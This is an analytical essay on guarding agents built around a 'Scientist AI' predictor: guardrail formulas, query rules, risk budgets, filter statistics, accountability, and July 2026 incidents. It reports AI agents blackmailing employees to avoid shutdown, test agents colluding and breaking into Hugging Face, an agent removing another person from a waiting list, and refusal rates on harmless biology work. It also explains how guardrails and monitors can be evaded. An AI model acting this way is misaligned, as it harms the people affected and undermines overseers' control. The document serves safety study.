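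An operator who can retrain the predictor may even remove the main premise of the argument. After a year, the company has thousands of records of its program's repairs. It could use them to train the predictor to favour commands that brought the server back, which would reward answers for their effects. The designers state that training the predictor on its own interactions with feedback from the results falls outside the setting they analysed. Adding the same records as ordinary observations would stay within that setting. Both procedures use the same data, so an auditor would have to inspect the training code to tell them apart.

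### Honest answers and harmful plans

Now suppose the company wants the server to keep running all next year. The scaffold sends three plans to the predictor, which estimates how likely each is to succeed.

| Plan | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Repair faults as they occur | 90% |
| Also rent spare servers in three countries | 97% |
| Also remove the staff's permission to shut the program down | 99% |

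All three estimates may be correct, since staff do sometimes switch things off by mistake. A scaffold that picks the plan with the highest estimate will carry out the third. The program will then have gathered resources and protected itself from shutdown, although nobody wrote either aim into the scaffold and the predictor has no aims.

Bengio's group warned in 2025 that instrumental goals could return in this way. Training a model to be honest does not prevent this, because an honest predictor has to report that extra resources and uninterrupted operation raise the chance of success.

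Critics of Scientist AI raise a similar problem. If a user asks how to cure cancer, the truthful answer may be to build an AI agent that does the research. Someone who follows this advice ends up with the kind of system that Scientist AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

By itself, the predictor only rates the statements it receives, so a person or a program must first supply a plan to build an agent. But a scaffold that uses a language model to generate thousands of candidate plans will probably produce such a plan sooner or later.

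A better reply is to ask the predictor further questions. If it rates an agent as the most likely route to a cure, it can also estimate the chance that people would lose control of that agent, and the guardrail can then withhold the recommendation. In the server example, the scaffold could query the predictor on whether each plan would make the program harder to stop, which would expose the third plan. This works only if someone has defined harm broadly enough. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They do not need such a definition for the predictor, because nothing in its training searches for gaps in the definition. But a scaffold that compares thousands of plans searches for those gaps, even if its programmer never intended it to.

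A third reply is to choose a narrower goal. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent built on Scientist AI could do research by choosing the experiments that best distinguish between competing theories, provided those experiments pass a safety check. Such an agent has less reason to gather resources than one told to cure cancer by any means, but it still has some, since a larger laboratory would produce more information.

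Some researchers outside LawZero doubt that a lack of agency would be enough even without a scaffold. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven safety techniques against seven general ways they might fail. They concluded that Scientist AI, as proposed that year, was one of the two techniques with the fewest weaknesses in theory. But they suggest that agency may emerge almost inevitably in a sufficiently capable system, and that a superintelligent chatbot could talk people into giving it tools. The 2026 theorem partly addresses this worry, since it limits the chance that training produces a predictor with hidden goals. It does not help if a user asks for a persuasive message and then sends it.

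Dung and Mai also expect AI systems trained in this way to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would tempt developers to use something else. But Bengio expects them to have similar training costs and perhaps reason better. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and ran no experiments, and Bengio's expectation is not based on a trained full-scale model.

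### Could the same mathematics cover an agent?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio proposes building an agent much as an outside operator might, by querying a model about the consequences of actions. The system would query the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the results to choose its actions.

In the proposal, unlike in a homemade loop, the developer trains the policy and the guardrail together, as one neural network that answers questions about actions and questions about harm. If the developer trains them separately, a clever policy may find actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. Bengio considers a fully adversarial contest between the two hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect. Joint training lets the developer keep the policy from optimising too hard where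 the guardrail is uncertain. The network would also estimate how far its own answers can be trusted, so that the system could reject questions it cannot answer reliably. Bengio regards this estimate as helpful but not formally necessary.

According to Bengio, such an agent would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal. "Challenging" here means that a network with random parameters could achieve the goal only by extraordinary luck. The guarantee would require training a model from scratch, because it would not hold for an adapted version of an existing model. That training would take about as much computation as the leading models use, which LawZero cannot afford. The guarantee would not cover misuse. Bengio acknowledges that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself.

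In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove their bound only for the predictor and list safety cases for agentic scaffolds as future work. LawZero describes agentic extensions as its current research. The interview explains how a proof for an agent might go, but it does not give the definitions and assumptions needed to check it.

Even if the claim is right, it does not fully cover a program like the one that repairs the server. If the scaffold permits three commands, a network with random parameters will choose the one that deletes the backups about a third of the time. Deleting them is harmful but not challenging, so the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee also depends on the developer training both parts together. A company that writes its own loop around a predictor has not done this, so its search may still select a command that the guardrail misjudges.

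### Do safety tests carry over from a model to an agent?

Without a proof, a developer has to rely on tests, and many safety tests are questionnaires. In one, the model plays a babysitter who must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are unlikely to show how the same model behaves in a scaffold.

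They point to four differences between a model answering a questionnaire and an agent. First, a model answering a questionnaire might read that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then have to say whether it would. An agent in that position would see colleagues chatting about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about an upgrade and a folder of deployment files, and would have to work out for itself what these meant. Second, an agent can combine many harmless-looking commands into a harmful sequence instead of picking option A or B. Third, it sees the results of its actions and can adapt to them over a long period. Fourth, the scaffold's memory and planning prompts change how the model reasons.

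Several experiments suggest that these differences matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite two studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents, without any trick to get around their safety training. In another study, researchers applied ordinary training from human feedback to a model that had learned to misbehave. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. That result is the most direct evidence that safety training can improve a model's answers without making an agent safe.

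They also cite a study in which agents built on models from all the leading developers blackmailed a company's employees in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down. This shows that agents can behave badly even when the user's request is harmless. The blackmail results alone do not establish that a questionnaire would have missed the problem, since that would require asking the same models what they would do.

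Another weakness, which exists before anyone builds an agent, is that models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different answers to the same question about its future behaviour, at least one is wrong.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and consider the question empirical and still open. They do not know how large the gap between a model and an agent usually is, or how it changes with more safety training. They also accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be a valid test of a model used only for chat.

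Their evidence concerns chatbots, and a Scientist AI predictor would need different tests. Because it takes no actions, a tester would check whether its probabilities are accurate, not what it would do. But these results may not carry over to an agent either. In arguing for the predictor's accuracy, Bengio and colleagues assume that it becomes accurate on the mix of questions it will be asked in use, and they accept that it may remain overconfident on rare ones. A scaffold changes that mix. If it searches for unusual ways to reach a goal, it will send the predictor many of the rare questions on which errors are most likely.

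Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend testing agents in realistic settings where they have an opportunity to cause trouble. To check a test, researchers can run it on models they have trained to misbehave, placing each model in several scaffolds. A test that fails to catch those models is unlikely to catch others. Testing this way is slower and more expensive than using a questionnaire, and it cannot cover the scaffolds that other people build after a model's release, in which the model may behave differently.

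## Which questions should the model be allowed to answer?

A developer can decide which questions its model will answer for other people, even though it cannot test every scaffold they will build. Query scope is the set of questions that a given user may ask, or that the model may answer for that user. The developer can limit it with rules about types of question, such as a rule against writing plans. Or it can have a program estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the risk of harm. Both methods work only while users must go through the developer's checks to reach the model.

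### Rules by type of question

A rule that refuses questions by type is easy to apply and explain. Users know in advance what the model will refuse, and an auditor can check the rule with a list of sample questions. Whether it's a good rule depends on what honest users would lose, what someone building an agent would gain without it, and whether a single query is enough for the developer to tell these users apart.

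| Type of question | Honest uses | What an agent builder gains | Does one query reveal the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts ("Is this disk full?") | Study, fault-finding, checking a claim | Background knowledge and a reading of the current situation | No |
| Consequences of a given action ("Will the server recover if someone deletes the old logs?") | Comparing treatments, repairs or policies; checking an action for harm | A score for each action, so that a program can pick the best | No |
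| Plans ("List the steps for restoring the server") | Manuals, project schedules, emergency drills | Several actions at once, already in order | It reveals the goal, but not whether a person or a program will carry out the steps |
| An agent's next move ("What will the engineer type next?") | Detecting fraud, forecasting markets, supervising another AI | A command ready to run | It reveals the agent's role and perhaps its goal, but not what the user will do with the forecast |
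| Code for an agent ("Write a program that sends the log to a model and runs the answer") | Ordinary automation, commercial software | The scaffold itself | It often reveals that someone is building an agent, but rarely what for |
| The model itself ("How often are your 90% estimates right?") | Auditing, setting safety margins | Knowledge of where the model makes mistakes and what its guardrail blocks | Seldom |

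Requests for agent code are the easiest to recognise, but refusing them would achieve little. An operator needs the code only once and can write a basic loop by hand or download one. Refusals would mostly affect programmers doing ordinary work.

Bengio's group advised leaving the AI itself out of queries, and a developer could turn this advice into a rule for users. But the developer would have to exempt its own safety checks, because the Scientist AI guardrail works by asking the predictor what would happen if the system released a certain answer, which is a question about the system.

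Sorting questions by subject doesn't separate good purposes from bad ones either. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a filter for harmful requests, points out that categories such as cyber abuse, violence and self-harm each include both harmful and legitimate requests. The filter's written rules therefore list both the behaviour to block and the contexts to allow, such as journalism, victim support, legal discussion and defensive analysis.

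Rules that restrict questions by type work best when they list the few types the model may answer. A hospital could offer its staff a model that answers only questions about medical scans. Someone could still build an agent around it, but the agent would know little about other subjects. Such a list makes the model less general, which is a problem for a model meant to speed up science, because it has to answer questions in many fields, including questions nobody has thought of yet.

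### Why a ban on questions about agents is not enough

Suppose the developer refuses all hypothetical-agent queries. The program that repairs the web server can no longer ask what an engineer would do. It can still ask how likely each permitted command is to bring the server back, which found the most effective command in the earlier example with three repairs. At step t, with history hₜ and permitted actions A, the program chooses:

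```
aₜ = argmax over a in A of Q(success | hₜ, do(a))
```

A rule about queries can restrict the values of Q that the model gives out, but not the `argmax`, which runs on the operator's computer. The grandmaster-level chess program of Ruoss and colleagues chooses its moves this way. In a game of 40 moves with about 30 legal choices each, it would query the model for about 1,200 estimates of winning chances and never for a move.

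Rewording a question can also change its type. Because every Scientist AI query is about a statement, a request for a plan can become "These steps would restore the server within an hour." A question about an agent can become "The engineer's next command will delete the old logs." To apply a rule based on question type, the developer needs a second program to classify statements by subject, and that program will make mistakes.

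The developer could also ban consequence queries, but then a doctor could not compare treatments, and a scientist could not ask what an experiment would probably show. The ban would also disable the guardrail, which has to estimate the consequences of releasing an answer. Even if the developer exempted the guardrail, outside companies could not use the predictor to check the actions of other agents, which is one of the main uses its designers propose. The question "How likely is this command to destroy the customers' data?" has the same wording whether the company means to block the command or run it.

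A scaffold is easier to recognise from many queries than from one, for example when hundreds arrive in quick succession and differ only in the proposed action. But a doctor comparing three treatments produces a small version of the same pattern. People can also split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless, so checking queries one at a time will miss some harmful projects, whatever the rule.

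### A risk estimate for each answer

The Scientist AI guardrail doesn't depend on the type of question. People first name a harmful event H, such as the loss of the customers' orders. The predictor then estimates the probability of H twice, once supposing that the system releases the answer q and once supposing that it stays silent. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define the rule in terms of the difference:

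```
Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(stay silent))

Withhold the answer if Δ ≥ α.
```

Here c is the context, which typically includes the query and can include earlier ones. The designers choose the threshold α in advance, low enough to leave a margin for errors in the estimates. Logit gives the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p / (1 − p) is the odds. A probability of 20%, for example, means odds of 1 to 4 and log-odds of about −1.39. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so adding 2.3 multiplies them by about ten.

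| Probability of harm if silent | After an increase of 0.01 | After an increase of 0.7 | After an increase of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.01 in a million | 2 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 1% | 1.01% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 50.2% | 66.8% | 90.9% |

This scale makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. An answer that raises the risk of a pandemic from one in a million to ten in a million adds only nine millionths to the probability, but it makes the disaster ten times as likely. Under a rule based on differences in probability, that increase would hardly count.

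The same scale can give odd results for common harms. With α = 0.7, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raises a risk from one in a billion to one in 100 million, but release one that raises a risk from 10% to 15%, an increase of only 0.46 on that scale. Designers who care about both cases would need different thresholds for different harms, or a second limit on the added probability.

Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so Bengio and colleagues replace extreme probabilities with a fixed minimum or maximum before they calculate log-odds for the deployment as a whole. If the minimum were one in 10,000, an increase in the probability of a rare harm from one in a million to one in 20,000 would count as no change. The designers therefore have to set the minimum well below any risk they want to detect.

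### Who names the harm?

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of the harm, H, to people because it is a judgement about values. People can describe the harm in ordinary language, and the predictor can take several readings of the description into account. But a guardrail cannot assess the risk of a harm that nobody has described.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case that few designers would have foreseen. An Australian man was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It removed the person at the front of the waiting list and could not undo this when the man asked. A guardrail against weapons or mass harm would not have stopped the agent, but one against "harm to other people" might have, if the predictor counted losing a place in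 a gym class as harm.

Broad descriptions catch more cases but leave more room for interpretation. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed blocking an action if it would be harmful under any sufficiently plausible reading of the rules. Suppose the predictor assigns a 10% probability to a reading that counts inconvenience as harm. An action has an 80% chance of causing harm on that reading and no chance on the only other reading. The average risk over both readings is 8%, which would pass a limit of 10%. The stricter rule would block the action if the designers count 10% as plausible enough. That rule protects people better when the wording is unclear, but it also blocks more useful actions.

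H could also be the event that someone builds a dangerous agent around the model. A single answer about a full disk would barely change the probability of that event. The guardrail would therefore release that answer, and probably the next one too, even though this choice of H seems to address the problem directly.

### When silence is not safe

The rule compares releasing an answer with saying nothing, so it assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes it isn't, and that those cases need a separate analysis. If a nurse asks whether two drugs are dangerous together and the system doesn't answer, a patient could die. Silence can also convey information. If a system publishes forecasts for every bank except one, that bank's customers may assume it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

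The formula can handle some of these cases because the predictor estimates the risk of silence as well as the risk of answering. If silence is more dangerous, Δ is not positive and the guardrail releases the answer. But if both choices are dangerous, the rule only chooses between them, so the designers have to provide a better option.

Lu and Bengio describe several alternatives to a plain refusal. The program that controls an agent's tools could permit the action, add restrictions, request a revised plan, pass the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. In their example, an agent proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the program would compare each estimate with a limit set in advance. If the patch is likely to work but might interrupt the service,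 the program could delay it until night, when few people would notice an interruption.

### Questions with very improbable premises

A guardrail can also reject a question because of what it assumes. The 2025 paper proposes rejecting questions with contradictory premises, because an impossible premise leaves the answer undefined. It also proposes rejecting questions whose premises have a probability below a small threshold, especially where an answer could do harm.

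An improbable premise is risky because the calculation divides by the premise's probability, so small errors have large effects. Suppose the premise has a probability of ten in ten billion, and the premise and the statement together have a probability of one in ten billion. The correct answer is 10%. If a program overestimates the joint probability by only five in ten billion, it will answer 60%.

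This check would catch some of the misleading questions about agents described earlier, such as what an engineer did to revive a server whose disk had physically failed. It would miss most consequence queries, because a premise like "someone deletes the old logs" is ordinary, and the question stays ordinary no matter how many others the scaffold sends with it.

The threshold is also hard to set, because any detailed description is improbable. If each of the 50 lines in a server log had a 50% chance of reading as it does, the probability of the whole log would be about one in a quadrillion. A simple limit would reject the log even though every line is true. The developer could apply the limit only to assumptions and exempt recorded observations, but would then need to stop users from presenting assumptions as records. Engineers who plan for a once-in-10,000-years flood also need answers about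 improbable events. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail could let a person decide whether to allow such questions.

### What deployed filters achieve

No one has built a full-scale Scientist AI guardrail, so its error rate has not been measured. The closest evidence comes from filters that companies use with chatbots. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes input filters, which check what a user sends, from output filters, which check what the model produces. Most of these filters check whether a text breaks a policy and do not estimate what will happen after someone reads it.

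Anthropic's first system of this kind used an input filter and an output filter to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company reported that the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that adding training examples generated from a list of harmless topics improved the filters' resistance to attacks by more than 40%.

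According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's first protection system increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The company says its newer system increases computation by about 1%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how they reduced the compute their filters need. They first replaced the separate input and output filters with a single filter that reads each answer together with the question. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute. They then put a filter that needs less compute in front of it, so that the more demanding one had to check only about a tenth of the traffic. In the final version, the first filter is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. It needs almost no extra compute because the model has already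 produced that activity while writing its answer.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (separate input and output filters) | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for question and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and filter together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

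A "serious weakness" here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts, but found only one serious weakness. That is too few to rank the newest designs, because testers would still have expected to find only one or two if the final system had been no better than the single filter in the second row. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme also broke the two-stage system in the third row completely, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

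To measure refusals, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 55,000 of every million requests to the second stage, and the system would have refused about 500. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful, a million requests contain ten harmful ones, so at least 490 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes.

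Even a low error rate can disrupt agents because they make many requests. If each request has an independent 0.05% chance of being refused, a task of 200 requests has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

An average refusal rate over all traffic also hides how often a model refuses people who work on sensitive subjects. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on 844 protein sequences and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with all of them and objected to only one, a harmless sequence in which it mistook two valid letters for errors. If one request in a thousand were about a harmless protein and a system refused 37.6% of these, those refusals would add less than 0.04 percentage points to its overall refusal rate, but a biologist would find the system close to useless.

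The test also shows why a refusal is weak evidence that a model has recognised a danger. Sonnet 5 appeared to detect a share of the toxins about ten times as large when the researchers counted its refusals as correct warnings as when they left them out. A model that avoids a whole subject will block many dangerous requests without distinguishing them from safe ones.

These results concern subjects such as weapons and toxins, where the text itself often reveals the danger. A filter trained on these subjects would not learn to block a question about deleting backups. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a filter could detect someone building an agent for an ordinary-looking purpose.

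The filters' two-stage design may be more useful for Scientist AI than their error rates. For each named harm, the guardrail needs two risk estimates in addition to the answer, so checking five harms would take ten. If a fast first stage selected 5.5% of answers for a full check, as the probe does, checking one harm would require only 11% more estimates instead of 200%. Rules based on question type could help select those answers. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a fast filter to recognise whether a conversation concerns biology, and runs a check that takes more computation only if it does. If the rules are used only to decide which answers get a full check, mistaking a question's type may waste some computation, but it does not automatically lead to an honest user being refused.

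Checking may also become faster. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) describe a chip that would run a small filter in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times as fast as a leading graphics processor. They have not yet manufactured the chip, so these figures are estimates from simulations.

### How small risks add up

A guardrail can approve every answer and still allow a large risk. Suppose that α is 0.01 and that each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a harm by just under 0.01. The guardrail releases them all. If the effects add up, the total increase is almost 10. For a harm that starts at one in a million:

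```
Log-odds at the start:      ln(0.000001 / 0.999999) ≈ −13.8
After 1,000 answers:        −13.8 + 1,000 × 0.01    ≈ −3.8
Probability after 1,000:    1 / (1 + e^3.8)         ≈ 0.02
```

The harm is now about 2% likely. A scaffold that queries the model every ten seconds would reach that probability in less than three hours. Each answer adds the same amount to the log-odds, but later answers add more to the probability. The first adds about one in 100 million, and the last adds about one in 5,000.

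For this reason, Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit, A_safe, for the deployment as a whole. The rule for single answers does not guarantee that the total will stay below this limit.

The simplest solution is to divide the total limit equally among the answers. If the designers allow the odds of harm to double, which adds about 0.7 to the natural logarithm of the odds, each of 1,000 answers may add at most 0.0007. The predictor would then have to distinguish a risk of one in a million from a risk of 1.0007 in a million. An error far too small to matter for a single answer could decide whether the system releases it. For a service that handles 100 million queries a day, each answer's share would be 0.000000007 even if the limit covered only one day, so this method would work only if nearly all answers had no measurable effect.

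The effects may not simply add up, either. Giving the same fact 1,000 times is hardly more dangerous than giving it once, but two facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that a real deployment requires establishing how the risks of single answers combine.

For a fixed list of n questions, there is a way of measuring the risks that makes them add up exactly. Let Lᵢ be the log-odds of harm if the system releases the first i answers and then stays silent. The effect of answer i is Lᵢ − Lᵢ₋₁, and the sum is:

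```
(L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + … + (Lₙ − Lₙ₋₁) = Lₙ − L₀
```

Everything in the middle cancels, leaving the effect of the whole list. This handles repeated and combined facts correctly if the predictor's estimates are accurate. But the predictor must take every earlier answer into account, so the system has to record them. It also does not solve the problem of live use, in which the next question depends on the last answer and on events in between.

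### What a risk budget would have to record

Bengio and colleagues suggest an "online risk budget" as one way to enforce the overall limit. The system would start with a permitted total risk, subtract the estimated risk of each answer it releases, and stop or call in a person when the budget runs out. They leave the details to future work, and one of the most important is whose answers should count towards the same budget.

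| Budget for | What the system has to record | What it would still miss | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The answers released so far and their estimated risks | An operator who starts a new session and supplies the old history | Low, if the developer deletes the record when the session ends |
| One account | The same, for as long as the harm could build up | An operator with several accounts | High: months of someone's medical, legal or business questions |
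| A group of accounts | The same, plus evidence that the accounts belong together, such as payments or similar queries | People whose connection leaves no trace | Highest: a record of who works with whom, including mistaken links |

A per-session budget does little against a scaffold, because the scaffold keeps the agent's memory outside the model. It can end the session after every query and paste the history into the next one. The developer could estimate the risk from the pasted history, but the operator decides what it contains.

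Even sessions that are meant to be separate can affect each other. Lu and Bengio describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to take a cybersecurity test independently, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service. Roughly 700 of them helped break into the AI platform Hugging Face. A budget for each session would have measured each agent's contribution separately. Records alone would not have been enough either, because a team at OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorised communication in May, but nobody connected it to a wider danger until July.

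A budget for each account would still limit an agent that restarts every day, but it must not reset before the harm has had time to develop. An account allowed to add 0.7 to the log-odds every month could add 8.4 in a year, which would raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 0.4%. Without resets, honest users who ask many questions would eventually run out. At an average of 0.0005 per answer, a company whose agent makes 200 queries a day would use up a budget of 0.7 in a week.

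Users can combine the budgets of several accounts. Ten accounts with 0.7 each could raise the log-odds by 7, multiplying the odds by about 1,100. Linking related accounts would prevent this, but the links would sometimes be wrong. For example, students who don't know each other might share a budget because they use the same university network, and one student's project could cause the system to refuse another's.

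The developer could protect privacy by storing only the running total for each account and deleting the questions, since a single number reveals little about a user. But the total does not show which facts the user already has, so the predictor could not estimate whether the next answer would complete something dangerous. It would need at least a summary of the earlier answers, and a summary detailed enough to be useful would also reveal a good deal about the user.

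There are other reasons to keep query logs. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* notes that data from live filtering can show how people use a system and how they get around its filters. Lu and Bengio want developers to collect much more, including an agent's actions, its tool calls and any later incidents, and to make this evidence comparable between countries. They say researchers still have to work out how to do this while protecting privacy and commercial secrets. Larger collections would make slow or scattered misuse easier to detect, but the harm would also be greater if someone stole them or used them to watch the people asking the questions.

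Some customers already refuse to let a developer store their data, which is one reason OpenAI's Codex resends the whole history with every query. For these customers, a budget that lasts longer than a single query would need a record on their own computers, so they would be keeping the count that is supposed to limit them.

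## Who should be allowed to run the model, and who answers for it?

If the repair program deletes the only copies of the customers' orders, the customers will want to know who is responsible. One firm trained the model, and another may have served it over the internet. The engineer's company wrote the scaffold, and the engineer started it. A storage firm accepted the command to delete the orders, and a data centre supplied the computers. Several of them could have prevented the loss, but each saw only part of what was happening.

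### What each party can see and stop

Chan and colleagues use "developer" for anyone who helps build an AI system, including the people who write its scaffold. A deployer runs a system and serves it to others. Some deployers offer a bare model for which customers supply their own scaffold, and others offer a finished agent. The operator, who runs the scaffold and sets its goal, can be the developer, the deployer, the user or a company in between.

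| Party | In the server example | Usually sees | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The firm that trained the model | Its own training runs and tests | A release, before it happens |
| Deployer | The firm whose computers answer the queries, often the developer | Queries and answers | An answer or an account |
| Operator | The engineer's company | The goal, history, tools and results | The whole loop |
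| User | The engineer | Whatever the scaffold displays | Whatever the operator lets them stop |
| Tool provider | The firm that stores the backups | Requests to its own service | A request to its own service |
| Compute provider | The data centre that runs the scaffold | Who rents its machines and how heavily they use them | The machines |

The storage firm receives a valid command to delete some files. It can't tell whether a person or a program sent the command, or whether other copies exist. The deployer sees a question about whether deleting the backups would bring the server back, but not what happens after the model answers. It may not keep the question, since some deployers choose not to store what customers send. Only the operator has all of this information, and the operator's conduct may be what an investigator wants to examine.

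*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the credit card, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Each can therefore blame the others, and a court might hold someone responsible who could not reasonably have prevented the purchase.

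The white paper proposes that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. It also proposes that developers, deployers and users agree on basic good practice, so that after an accident people can ask who didn't follow it. Its seven suggested practices include limiting an agent's actions, monitoring it automatically and keeping the ability to interrupt it. The right division of responsibility depends on the setting. For example, more may fall on the doctor who uses an agent to diagnose patients in a hospital, but on the company if it sells the same agent to the public as an app.

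Shavit and colleagues want accountability to reduce harm as efficiently as possible, which can mean giving several parties a reason to act. Suppose losing the orders would cost $1 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The engineer's company could prevent most of that loss by keeping a second copy for $500 a year. A developer would not spend $5 million on better training to protect one such customer. But if its model runs in 10,000 similar companies, their expected losses come to $100 million a year, and preventing a tenth of them would save $10 million a year, more than the training costs.

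Chan and colleagues assess three ways to make agents more visible to the other parties. With an agent identifier, the storage firm would know that a program sent the command and could hold it until a person confirmed. Real-time monitoring would let a deployer interrupt a run, and an activity log would let an investigator reconstruct it later. They do not call for immediate adoption, because these measures could erode privacy and concentrate power. They consider visibility especially important when an organisation with a crucial role in society, such as a bank, builds agents for its own use. People outside the organisation may not know that these agents exist.

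### Four forms of access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes a middle course between keeping a model secret and publishing it. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets others use it remotely. It has to restrict what people can do with the model and prevent them from bypassing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. This is much easier with an internet service than with software that customers run themselves.

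| Form of access | Who can use the model | Controls that remain | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Almost anyone with an account | Filters, query limits, logs, closing an account | Reliable knowledge of who the users are |
| Verified users | People and organisations the developer has checked | The same, plus a known identity and a contract | Often some of the filters |
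| Supervised research access | Selected researchers on the developer's premises or machines | The same, plus supervision and control over what leaves the building | Some secrecy |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Licence terms, and whatever tool and compute providers enforce | Filters, limits, logs and the power to withdraw the model |

A user can build an agent under any of these arrangements, because a scaffold needs only the model's answers. Under the first three, the developer can close the account, and the loop's next call to the model will fail. But the agent's history remains on the operator's computer, and a scaffold can switch models in the middle of a task, so the operator can continue with another firm's model if a good enough one exists. Closing an account is therefore most effective when few models can do the job.

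Developers have begun to restrict some of their strongest models to selected users. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model at the time. It offered the model only to certain customers, as a limited research preview, while its own staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. A programme like this limits what outsiders can do, but the developer can use the model heavily without having to apply for access.

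Checking users reduces the number of malicious ones but doesn't keep them all out. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 10 of them intend to break into computers. If the check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones, it will turn away about 50 honest people and still admit one attacker. That attacker may get a version with fewer filters than the public one. The developer has to weigh this against the benefit to the roughly 940 honest users who pass the check, many of whom may need the model to find weaknesses before attackers do.

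Checking a user's identity and purpose also doesn't establish that they can keep an agent under control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is about as trustworthy as applicants get. As a trusted tester, it can switch off filters that developers apply for the public. But in July 2026, one of its tests led to attacks on real people.

### Three incidents in July 2026

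The operators in that month's incidents were two AI developers and a government institute. All three were running tests, which developers and evaluators often conduct with fewer safeguards than a service open to the public would have.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the trouble came from a research model that it never intended to release. The roughly 1,200 agents that shared messages and the 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face were part of a much larger experiment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts the total at tens of thousands of agents.

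OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a team inside the company saw unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff repaired it, but the leaders handling the problem did not know what the first team had seen in May, and the tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI security alert led to an investigation. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

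OpenAI already had tools that could have shortened this delay. Its monitors for the models' written reasoning covered most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. When OpenAI later applied its current monitoring system to the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also repeated the test with the scaffold and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. The white paper listed automatic monitoring as a good practice in 2023, but OpenAI had not applied it everywhere that it was itself the operator.

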